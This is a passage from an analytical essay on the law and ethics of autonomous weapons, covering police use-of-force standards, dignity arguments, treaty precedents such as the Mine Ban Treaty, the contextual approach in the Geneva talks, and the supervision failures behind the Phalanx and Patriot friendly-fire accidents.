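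The law of war also requires less individual attention to each soldier than the phrase "individual judgement" suggests. An army may attack enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, even while they sleep. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, calls this "categorical" targeting and argues that it leaves some room for autonomous weapons. In combat, then, attackers must check whether a person is a combatant and whether he has surrendered or is helpless, but police owe him far more individual attention.

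### What police must ask before using force

The people climbing the ladder could be commandos, thieves, refugees or a harbour pilot. The stricter police standards usually apply to force against anyone but an enemy fighter. These standards are set out mainly in the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990. The principles are not a treaty, but human-rights bodies use them to interpret the right to life.

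Under the Basic Principles, officers are to try non-violent means first and may use force only if those means fail or have no prospect of working. Force must be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and the officer's legitimate aim. Officers may use firearms only against grave dangers, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

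All of these tests apply to one person at one moment, so the turret's low average risk of death doesn't settle whether force passes them. Force against the harbour pilot on the ladder is unnecessary because he poses no threat. Force against a thief may be necessary until he drops his knife and starts to climb down, but not after that. If he is ten metres above the water, gas that would be proportionate on the deck might make him fall.

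The Basic Principles encourage states to develop less-lethal weapons, so that officers need their guns less often, but also require them to evaluate these weapons carefully and control their use. *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019), published in final form by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in 2020, gives more detailed advice. It applies the same general tests to any use of force: legality, precaution, necessity, proportionality, non-discrimination and accountability. It also covers testing, monitoring, training and medical help.

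Heyns warned in 2014 that rubber bullets, tear gas and water cannon had caused deaths as well as injuries (Common Dreams, 2014). He feared that officers would rely on the label "less lethal" without asking whether the force was excessive. A rule that lets machines use any weapon with that label would turn that mistake into policy.

### Whether the judge must be human

This doesn't by itself show that a human must make the judgement. Brehm argues for that conclusion from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. In cases about the buffer zone in Cyprus, the court did not accept that disobeying a warning, carrying a suspected weapon or wearing an enemy uniform was enough to justify shooting someone. State agents had to keep "the ability to assess all parameters" of the situation. Brehm argues that a system whose designers fix its response in advance cannot meet that duty, because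 it treats the person as an instance of a type.

Brehm extends the conclusion to sentry machines with weapons labelled "non-lethal". Stopping someone for a minute may be a lawful check, but holding them longer may be a detention, which brings further duties. A machine that only detects, warns and incapacitates would not identify when a check had become a detention. She therefore asks for essentially the same human control over each use of force, whichever weapon the sentry carries.

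A defender of the turret could reply that the court has not ruled on a machine that assesses people individually. A future turret might ask a climber who he is, listen to the answer and wait. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that there was little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff the way a person can. That is now a weak basis for a permanent rule, since AI systems already hold fluent conversations and interpret video. The better reply is that a police officer can explain the decision afterwards and be punished for it.

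UN bodies have also left partly open whether autonomous systems may use less-lethal force. In 2020 the Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, ruled out fully autonomous systems at assemblies "where lethal force can be used" against participants. Heyns and another UN expert, Maina Kiai, had gone further in 2016, saying that officers should "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". Existing standards clearly require an individual judgement before the police use tear gas, but they are less clear on whether a machine could ever make that judgement.

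### Harm when nobody dies

Turkish security forces laid anti-personnel mines around their station, on land where villagers grazed animals. A boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the area and lost a leg. There was a fence with warning signs, and the authorities had told the villagers about the danger. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights still found that Turkey had violated his right to life, although he survived.

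The right to life covers some force that endangers life without ending it. Serious injury or severe mental suffering can also count as inhuman or degrading treatment, even if no one dies. A rule that reserves only lethal decisions for humans would let machines decide to inflict much of this harm. Privacy International (2026) reports a similar objection to the Geneva talks, that the word "lethal" limits scrutiny of the weapons.

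A weapon can also wrong people by discriminating against them, even if it kills no one. Human Rights Watch cites tests of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from their faces. Their error rate for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8 per cent, but for darker-skinned women it was above 34 per cent in two of the three. The tests date from 2018 and did not measure threat recognition. *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva talks by the Stop Killer Robots coalition, argues that developers can reduce such bias but cannot eliminate it, and gives this as a reason to ban anti-personnel systems outright.

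Human guards are biased too, so bias alone cannot decide the matter. A machine's bias is worse in one respect, because a single flaw affects everyone who meets any copy of the machine. But a flaw that testers can measure is easier to correct than the prejudices of a thousand guards.

### The argument from dignity

Heyns separated the question of whether machines that attack people "can" do it from whether they "should". In his view, even a machine that chose targets as well as a soldier should not attack people, because its victims would suffer "death by algorithm". Human Rights Watch argues that a killer must take each person's worth into account, and that only someone who understands what a death means can do so. A machine reduces the person to data points, so on this argument the killing violates dignity even if the target was lawful.

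Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that Birnbacher, Pop and others have criticised this reliance on dignity. One difficulty is that ordinary war already fails the standard, since an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider the worth of the individuals there. A victim also may not care whether a person or a program picked him.

Heyns argued that a human somewhere must decide to use lethal force and bear moral responsibility for each life taken. An artillery officer does this for a particular attack at a particular time. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon also decides to use lethal force, but the decision is vaguer because it covers whoever later matches the target profile. This difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks if the weapon runs for two minutes in a small area.

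The dignity argument also gives less support to drawing the line at people than its advocates suggest. It is persuasive because killing is so grave, and it is harder to see why a brief, harmless restraint would violate dignity in the same way. A speed camera reduces a driver to data without violating his dignity. For tear gas, the duties of police and the harm the gas does are stronger reasons to require a human decision.

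### Tear gas against a frightened guard

The hardest practical objection is that a machine with a mild weapon might hurt people less than the human it replaces. Heyns accepted this premise and, like Arkin, thought that a robot's ability to hold its fire could save a great many lives.

An invented example illustrates what the comparison leaves out. Suppose 10,000 harmless people approach a gate. A frightened guard with a rifle shoots one of them, who has an even chance of dying. A machine with tear gas gasses one in 50, and the gas kills one in 100,000 people exposed. A remote operator who watches through a camera and must approve each use of the gas prevents nine in ten of the machine's mistakes.

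| Who decides | People harmed by mistake | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with a rifle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Machine with tear gas | 200 | 0.002 |
| Remote operator with tear gas | 20 | 0.0002 |

The machine causes 1/250 as many deaths as the guard but harms 200 times as many people. Deaths alone give almost no reason to add the operator, but the operator also spares 180 people pain.

The table also shows that most of the safety comes from the tear gas and from moving the guard out of danger, neither of which depends on autonomy. A remote operator's life is not at risk, so the operator can be as patient as the robot. Brehm points out that removing the danger to officers also removes a main justification for deadly force.

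The objection that humans decide too slowly is weaker than it seems, because the rule still lets machines control some of the timing. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) ruled out fully autonomous weapons for police but imagined a hostage-taker who is exposed for a split second, too briefly for a sniper. Officers could choose him as the target and let the machine choose when to fire. Because the operator selected the person, the weapon is semi-autonomous.

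A remote operator cannot always make the decision, for instance if an enemy has jammed the link or there are too few operators for the number of gates. If the only choice is then between a frightened person with a rifle and a machine with gas, the rule against machines targeting people will sometimes lead to deaths that the machine would have avoided. Heyns openly accepted this. People who defend the rule only because machines make mistakes have no reason to accept those deaths once the machine is clearly better.

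### Landmines and electric fences

Landmines, which have injured people without a human decision for generations, are the best precedent for drawing the line at people. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and describes how states first restricted anti-personnel mines, then banned them in 1997. The treaty covers mines that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person and that will incapacitate, injure or kill. Mines that a vehicle sets off fall outside it, so the ban depends on whether a person or an object triggers the mine, not on whether anyone dies.

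The Mine Ban Treaty is a limited precedent. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because of the threat from Russia. A ban on machines that target people could come under the same pressure, especially from armies short of soldiers.

Electric fences are a harder case. An ordinary one has no target profile and doesn't pursue anyone. People can see it and know what will happen if they touch it, so the choice is theirs in a way that it isn't with a turret. Yet warning people isn't always enough. East Germany marked and fenced its border zone and told its citizens about it, but in 2001 the European Court of Human Rights still condemned the mines and automatic-fire devices there. Brehm also cites a commentary on the Geneva Convention for prisoners of war, according to which guards may not open fire automatically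 even on a prisoner who crosses an established "death line".

A cattle fence is acceptable and East Germany's border devices were not, largely because they differ in how badly they hurt people and what they stop people from doing. Supporters of drawing the line at people still need some measure of harm, at least to decide when a device is too mild to count as a weapon. They would also need it to judge a sprayer that released a puff of irritant whenever someone crossed a painted line, because it would be predictable like the fence but affect people like the turret.

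### The people inside the target

The ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature includes tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. Under its proposal, a machine could target a personnel carrier with ten soldiers inside, but not a soldier who had climbed out of it. The American exemption for point defence has the same gap, as the example of the piloted aircraft showed. Human Rights Watch wrote in its review of the 2023 directive that this exemption "may be legitimate", but objected that the directive still lets autonomous weapons target people after senior review.

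The result is consistent with the ICRC's legal reasoning, because a carrier stays a military objective whatever its passengers are doing, and a human gunner a kilometre away usually can't see inside it either. It is hard to defend on the dignity argument, because the soldiers in the carrier die without anyone deciding about them and without the machine even detecting them. Calling their deaths a side effect of destroying a vehicle is unconvincing, since an attack on a troop carrier is usually meant to stop the troops.

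Other parts of the proposals narrow the gap. Human Rights Watch's second ban would also apply to attacks on vehicles, so nobody could release a weapon against crewed tanks without meaningful control over where and when it struck. The ICRC would require supervision and keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. These conditions protect a crew from a machine that goes out of control, but they do not guarantee that a human chose to attack that crew.

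A stricter rule would treat any object that probably has people in it as a person, and make a human select it. This might weaken air defence only modestly. Crewed aircraft usually fly higher than sea-skimming missiles, so radar can detect them from further away, and they rarely arrive in numbers that overwhelm an operator. The rule would fail when the machine mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot system did in 2003, because nobody would know that people were aboard. It would also give an attacker a reason to put a person aboard an explosive boat, or to make a drone look occupied. The rule would be a greater handicap against a column of tanks, since an autonomous weapon that had lost contact with its operator could no longer attack the vehicles that armies most want it to find.

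## The case against fixed categories of any kind

Officials can apply a rule based on whether a weapon kills, defends or targets people before anyone knows where the weapon will be used. Two groups think such rules are a mistake. One wants commanders to judge each use by its setting, which could mean forbidding a jammer in one place and allowing a deadly gun in another. The other opposes restricting lethal autonomy at all, because a machine reliable enough to shoot down aircraft may be reliable enough to attack tanks.

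### Judging each use by its setting

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gives the fullest account of the contextual approach. It starts from the fact that a person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where, but is still responsible under the law of war. The study treats the attack as beginning at activation, because from then on everything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. A commander who leaves a weapon on for a month therefore needs assumptions about civilians that will hold for the whole month.

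The study asks whether the user can be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and still exercise judgement over the use of force. Users can achieve this in three ways. They can restrict the weapon's targets, area, running time and ammunition. They can control the surroundings, for example with an exclusion zone. And they can supervise the weapon and stop it. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another, so if an enemy is likely to jam the operator's link, the weapon needs a narrower list of targets and an automatic shutdown. The researchers applied these ideas to fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single combination would suit them all.

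The type of target matters partly because some objects change status. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes it.

### The same gun at sea and over a city

Suppose a navy has a radar-guided gun on a ship and mounts an identical one on the roof of a ministry. If an operator can stop them, the American directive puts both guns in the same exempt class because each protects a place with people in it, whereas the contextual test distinguishes between them.

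| Factor | Gun on the ship | Gun on the ministry roof |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Missiles flying fast just above the water | Drones and missiles, among police helicopters and hobby drones |
| Area | A few kilometres of open sea | A few kilometres of streets and housing |
| Duration | Minutes, when the crew expects an attack | Weeks, because an attack could come at any time |
| Civilians | The navy can warn ships and aircraft away | Residents cannot leave for weeks |
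| Ability to intervene | One crew watches a nearly empty radar screen | One crew watches a crowded screen |

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the gun fires a burst of 300 rounds, all of them miss, and each endangers one square metre where it lands. If 1,000 people are outdoors in each square kilometre of the city, a burst hits 0.3 people on average. If the only people near the ship are ten fishermen in 100 square kilometres of water, the average is 0.00003, which is 10,000 times lower.

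Even in the city, firing is worthwhile if the target really is a missile that would kill 20 people. The problem is leaving the gun to choose its own targets for weeks. If it fires at ten harmless objects in a month, it hits three people on the ground. Ammunition that bursts before landing would lower that number, but it wouldn't protect the crew of a police helicopter fired on by mistake. The rooftop gun is therefore unacceptable as an autonomous weapon, though it might be acceptable if an operator approved each target or the city closed its airspace for an evening.

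### What happened to the Geneva wording

The December 2025 text in Geneva adopted much of this approach in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a 2025 working paper on behalf of 42 states, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland noted "growing convergence" around it. The approach suits governments partly because commanders must already weigh circumstances under the law of war. Even states wary of new law have worked on that basis. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from 11 countries, including the United States and Britain, that build on existing humanitarian law.

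In its final week, the group reordered the phrase to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to put "human" before both nouns, presumably so that no government could count a software safeguard as control.

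Other changes in 2026 moved the text further from fixed categories. The chair's July draft dropped the limit to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted that limit restored, along with a ban on targeting people. Another United Nations transcript shows the chair stating for the record, shortly before the group adopted its report, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The chair added that the clause on effects belongs with the definition, so any system with the capability is included. This makes it harder for a government to argue that a tear-gas turret is exempt because its designers never meant it to kill.

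JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties at the November review conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting ends.

### From aircraft to tanks

People who object to any special restriction on lethal autonomy base their case on how well the machine performs. Boulanin and colleagues describe a similar position, which they call "technology-orientated", that a more sophisticated weapon can be given more tasks and needs less control from its user during an attack. They cite the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who argued against a general ban in 2013. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate told the September preparatory committee that autonomous weapons already offer big advantages.

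Opponents of fixed categories argue that air-defence systems already make hard identifications with lives at stake, because bombers share the sky with airliners, while a tank has no close civilian equivalent. An army that accepts some risk of shooting down 150 passengers needs a reason to refuse the risk of mistaking a bulldozer for a tank. They add that the law of war requires attackers to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and if a machine made fewer mistakes than a gunner, insisting on the gunner would lead to more civilian deaths. A weapon that needs human approval for each target is also useless once the enemy cuts its communications link, and the army might then fall back on artillery, which can be less precise.

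The usual reply is that the sky and the sea are simpler than ground where civilians live. Fewer objects move through them, many broadcast their identity, and a state can order civilian traffic away. Reliability depends on the setting as well as the machine. Suppose software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes one in 1,000 other vehicles for a tank. In a desert with 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, it would on average pick out 95 tanks and mistake another vehicle for a tank once in every ten such battles. On a road out of a besieged town, with five tanks among 10,000 vehicles, it would pick out about five tanks and ten civilian vehicles.

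Better recognition would reduce that second number, and software has improved greatly since Boulanin and colleagues judged in 2020 that a clever enemy could easily trick autonomous systems. But some dangers remain even when a system correctly identifies a tank. A family may be sheltering behind it, the crew may be climbing out with their hands up, or the enemy may have parked it beside a hospital.

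The reply defeats the general inference from aircraft to tanks. It doesn't justify a rule that permits autonomy in the air and forbids it on land, because a busy air corridor can be a harder setting for an autonomous weapon than a strip of front line that civilians left two years ago. For a tank column in empty desert, people who judge by context and people who judge by the machine's performance could agree on whether to allow autonomy.

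Both schools at the SIPRI and ICRC workshop accepted limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings and human supervision as a minimum, but they disagree about whether much better machines would still need them. The technology-orientated school thinks these measures compensate for flaws that engineers may one day remove. The other school thinks the measures are permanent, because the law requires a person to decide whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and no measurement settles that.

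The choice matters most for attacks on people. Boulanin and colleagues thought that a weapon aimed at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, but that a weapon aimed at people would probably always need it. Their case-by-case method thus came close to the fixed rule about people that the ICRC proposed the following year.

### Mines

States tried a contextual rule for anti-personnel mines before a ban. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons let armies lay long-lived mines if they fenced, marked and monitored the area. Elsewhere, the mines had to destroy or deactivate themselves. No more than one in ten could fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 could still work after 120 days. Many governments thought these rules too weak and agreed the Mine Ban Treaty a year later. Boulanin and colleagues write that signs and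 fences had proved ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians.

The protocol covered mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off, and critics feared that states would claim a different primary purpose. The 1997 treaty also dropped the word "primarily". It still does not ban vehicle mines as such, and it expressly exempts those with devices that explode when someone tampers with the mine. Some vehicle mines have tripwires or fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can set them off. The ICRC regards these as banned, but a few governments disagree.

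The treaty also makes the legality of one weapon depend on human control. It allows a Claymore, a small mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, when a soldier fires it but bans it when a tripwire sets it off, although the injuries are the same.

The United States also made a reliability argument in 1997, when it asked for an exception to the Mine Ban Treaty that would have allowed some of its self-destructing mines. The other negotiators refused, and the United States did not join. Self-destruction solved the problem of mines left behind after a war, but it didn't help a mine tell a soldier from a child. The case for exempting a machine that could make that distinction would be stronger.

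More than 160 states remain in the Mine Ban Treaty, and members have destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left between December 2025 and February 2026. They used the treaty's exit clause instead of claiming that their mines were something else, so the treaty's definition survived their withdrawal. A contextual rule would have let them stay and claim that a threatened border was a special case.

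The ICRC wants to use the language of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty for autonomous weapons. Its working paper proposes banning systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. This would leave machines that attack vehicles to other rules. The gap is serious, because a vehicle mine can't distinguish a troop carrier from a bus, and the 1997 treaty didn't protect bus passengers from such mines.

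### Blinding lasers and dazzlers

In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. It leaves out lasers that blind someone by accident and lasers aimed at optical equipment. It protects only the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, so a soldier looking through binoculars gets less protection. Negotiators did not accept a broader rule against blinding as a method of warfare.

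Dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's sight, stayed legal, but the difference between dazzling and blinding depends partly on distance. A spreading beam is roughly 100 times as intense at 20 metres as at 200, so a device that makes a distant driver look away could injure someone standing next to it. The treaty classifies lasers by their design and also requires all feasible precautions in their use, which amounts to a fixed category plus a duty that depends on context.

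The ban on blinding lasers has held fairly well. No state has openly fielded one, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser project around the time of the agreement. Disputes have still arisen, as in 2018, when the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen, which China denied. The ban's success is weak evidence that fixed categories work in general, because armies gave up little. They kept dazzlers, rangefinders and other ways of disabling a soldier, while an army that gave up autonomous attacks on tanks might lose a weapon it badly wants.

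### Tear gas in war and in policing

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 permits or prohibits the same riot-control agent depending on the setting. Police may use these agents, defined as chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends, but states may not use them "as a method of warfare".

One reason for such a strict rule is that soldiers under attack may mistake tear gas for something deadlier and retaliate in kind. Another is that armies use non-lethal weapons to make deadly ones more effective. In Vietnam, American forces used tear gas to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels and into the open, where gunfire and bombs could kill them. A rule that let machines use any non-lethal weapon would not account for this, since the gas and the gunfire could come from different machines.

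Both sides of the line are contested. The United States maintains, under a 1975 executive order, that its forces may use riot-control agents in war "in defensive military modes to save lives", for example to control rioting prisoners or when an enemy hides behind civilians. Most other states read the ban more strictly. In law enforcement, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention's members did not decide until 2021 that using such drugs as aerosols was inconsistent with law enforcement.

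The ban then failed in a large war. Ukraine has reported thousands of Russian attacks with tear gas and similar chemicals, often in grenades that drones drop into trenches. The body that oversees the convention found the tear gas CS in samples from a Ukrainian trench in 2024. The violation was clear under the rule, since a trench on an active front is not the site of a police operation, but the rule couldn't deter it. A ban on the canister itself might also have failed against a government willing to break it.

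This is the most favorable precedent for judging by context, though it involves a far simpler question than the contextual test for autonomous weapons. A court can usually tell a war from a riot, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a gun's sector was too wide for the number of fishing boats nearby.

### Whether anyone can check

The main objection to contextual tests is that outsiders can't verify them. An inspector can count mines in a depot but can't tell by examining a gun whether its crew limited it to one sector for ten minutes or left it running all night. The settings are in software and logs that armies keep secret. The officer who judges whether the settings are safe may also want to fire.

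Vague wording makes this problem worse, because a government could sign a vaguely worded text without changing anything. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record, shortly before the group adopted its report, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

Supporters of the contextual approach can answer that many categories are no easier to check. A supervised gun and an unsupervised one may be the same machine with a different setting, and the American exemptions also depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if operators merely rubber-stamp a machine's choices, it may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Nobody outside the control room could see the difference. This answer works well against categories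 based on supervision or purpose, but less well against a ban on a physical device, such as a blinding laser, which an inspector could take apart.

Some parts of a setting are also easier to check than critics suggest. A navy that closes an area to shipping has to announce it, and passing ships can report whether the zone exists. An army can express other conditions as numbers, such as ten minutes, five kilometres and two engagements, which auditors can check in logs. States can also compare their judgements before a war. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, produced a field manual of scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with legal questions, and ran four workshops during the final session where delegates worked through such cases (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs [UNODA], 2026). If two armies agree that the ministry gun fails, later disagreement about a similar gun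 becomes harder to pass off as honest confusion.

Numerical limits bring back some of the rigidity that the contextual approach was meant to avoid, since a ten-minute limit may be too long in a harbour and needlessly short in a desert. The ICRC accepts some rigidity and combines fixed limits on targets with a judgement of the setting. Under its proposal, an army could not let a machine attack a requisitioned fuel truck in a desert, even if a commander could show that no civilian was within 50 kilometres.

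## Point-defence weapons and the people who supervise them

People on different sides of the argument over autonomous weapons find point defence the easiest use to accept. The American directive exempts it from senior review when an operator supervises the weapon, and the ICRC and Human Rights Watch also leave room for it. Much of this acceptance depends on a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. Navies and armies have used such weapons for more than 40 years, so their accidents offer some evidence of whether that person can prevent a mistake.

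### How an automatic close-in gun works

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires 20-millimetre rounds, entered service on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980. It is the last layer of a ship's defence against missiles and aircraft that get past the others. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. An older Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, includes the decision to cease fire among the automatic steps.

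A search radar first sweeps the sky and the sea surface. An echo's delay gives an object's distance, and the change in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching. A narrower beam then locks on to anything of interest and measures its position many times a second so that the computer can work out its path.

The computer then checks that path against limits people have set in advance. Generally, the object must be approaching, moving fast enough and heading close enough to the ship. An object at distance R whose course is off by an angle θ will miss the ship by R × sin θ. At 5 kilometres, a course 10 degrees off gives a miss of about 870 metres, which could be too far away for the gun to fire. A course 2 degrees off gives a miss of about 175 metres, which might be close enough.

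These tests work well for missiles over open sea, but speed and heading don't show who owns an object or whether anyone is aboard. A friendly jet returning to an aircraft carrier also flies quickly and almost straight at the ship.

The gun has to aim at where the target will be. If a missile is 2 kilometres away and moving at 300 metres a second, and the rounds average 1,000, they meet after about 1.5 seconds, when the missile has covered another 460 metres. The radar also follows the outgoing rounds, and the computer measures how far they pass from the target and corrects the aim. When the target breaks up or turns away, the gun stops firing and the system resumes searching. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds, so firing at something harmless also leaves the ship with less ammunition for the next missile.

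### How much time a person has

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 metres a second covers the same distance in 15 seconds. Suppose the radar detects the missile at 15 kilometres and needs three seconds to confirm a track, and the gun must open fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away. The supervisor then has about 40 seconds to make a decision about the slower missile and 10 seconds for the faster one. The radar may not detect small missiles, or missiles hidden among echoes from the waves, until they are much closer.

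| Distance at detection | Missile speed (metres a second) | Time to impact | Time for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km | 300 | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 15 km | 1,000 | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 5 km | 300 | 17 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 5 km | 1,000 | 5 seconds | None |

In 40 seconds a supervisor could check another screen or ask over the radio whether a friendly aircraft is in the area. Ten seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but probably not to investigate an unclear case.

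An operator who must approve each shot and a supervisor who can only veto it have the same amount of time to decide. If they do nothing, the gun that needs approval doesn't fire, but the gun in automatic mode does. Automatic mode therefore protects the ship when a person decides too late, but it doesn't give anyone more time to think. Once the gun is firing, a veto can prevent little of the burst, since 300 rounds take four seconds.

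### The gun that hit a battleship

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces in Kuwait when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* records that flares and chaff (metal strips that reflect radar) confused the missile's guidance. The missile passed close behind the battleship, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down.

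Later that afternoon the ships responded to a false missile warning. According to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the crew of the British destroyer HMS Exeter saw smoke on the shore, where Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and warned that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri launched chaff, which drifted down between it and the American frigate USS Jarrett. Jarrett's crew had already set its Phalanx to engage automatically. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit Missouri.

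The gun's use met each of the tests people propose for reserving lethal decisions for humans. It was firing at an object, in defence, with a crew on board. The sailors were in danger because they were behind the target, and a rule about targets doesn't cover people behind them. Limiting the directions in which the gun could fire would have protected them.

People also made decisions that led to the accident. Exeter's crew mistook smoke for a launch, Missouri's crew fired the chaff, and Jarrett's crew left the gun in automatic mode near a friendly ship that was likely to use decoys. The choice of mode was the only one of these that a supervisor could have made calmly, before any alarm.

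### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision involve the US Army's Patriot, a missile system with a much longer range than Phalanx. *Patriot Wars* (2017) is an insider's account by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance after the accidents.

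Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system that the United States built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Anything falling towards America at that height during a nuclear war would almost certainly have been hostile, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

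When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers then upgraded the system to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to manage every step. In 1991 crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system and later reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the dangers of relying on automatic mode, but failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training.

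In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then left the system in automatic mode but ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person had taken a second look. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that this officer only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that they were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

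The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit. It switched on its own sensor near where the target should have been, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit.

This accident is more troubling than an operator falling asleep, because an officer did give the order that led to the launch but thought it meant something else. An observer who checked only whether a person had acted before the weapon fired would have concluded that human control was working.

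An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Getting approval often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Its crews fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. The rule had prevented accidents, but it could also have prevented an interception if Iraq had launched another missile. Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

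### Why supervisors miss mistakes

In 2004 the general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of work. A person who only monitors a machine loses track of what is happening around it and needs time to catch up when something goes wrong. Long periods without a failure also make the machine look infallible, so crews stop checking it. Their manual skills decline too, because the machine does the work.

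More automation can require more training, because an operator who has to know when to intervene must understand how the computer classifies objects and which situations cause it to make errors. Before 2003 the Army's training concentrated on routine drills that qualified crews for duty, and soldiers moved to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He adds that officials confidently claim to meet the Defense Department's requirement for "positive human control" even when that means little more than having someone at the console.

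The Army added oversight to the engagement process, used situations like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question the system's identifications. But it didn't lengthen training substantially, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Patriot's design also limits what training can achieve, because its automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement other than halting it.

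Hawley accepts automatic air defence because many ballistic missiles arriving together could overwhelm a crew, and an operator who distrusts the machine too much may interfere with interceptions it would have carried out correctly. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, with more practice on hard cases. He also wants more testing with expert users while engineers can still change the design. His account reflects the Army as he saw it up to 2017, so it doesn't show how well today's crews and software perform. But the weakness he describes is mainly human, and newer software wouldn't remove it.

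### When people decided to fire

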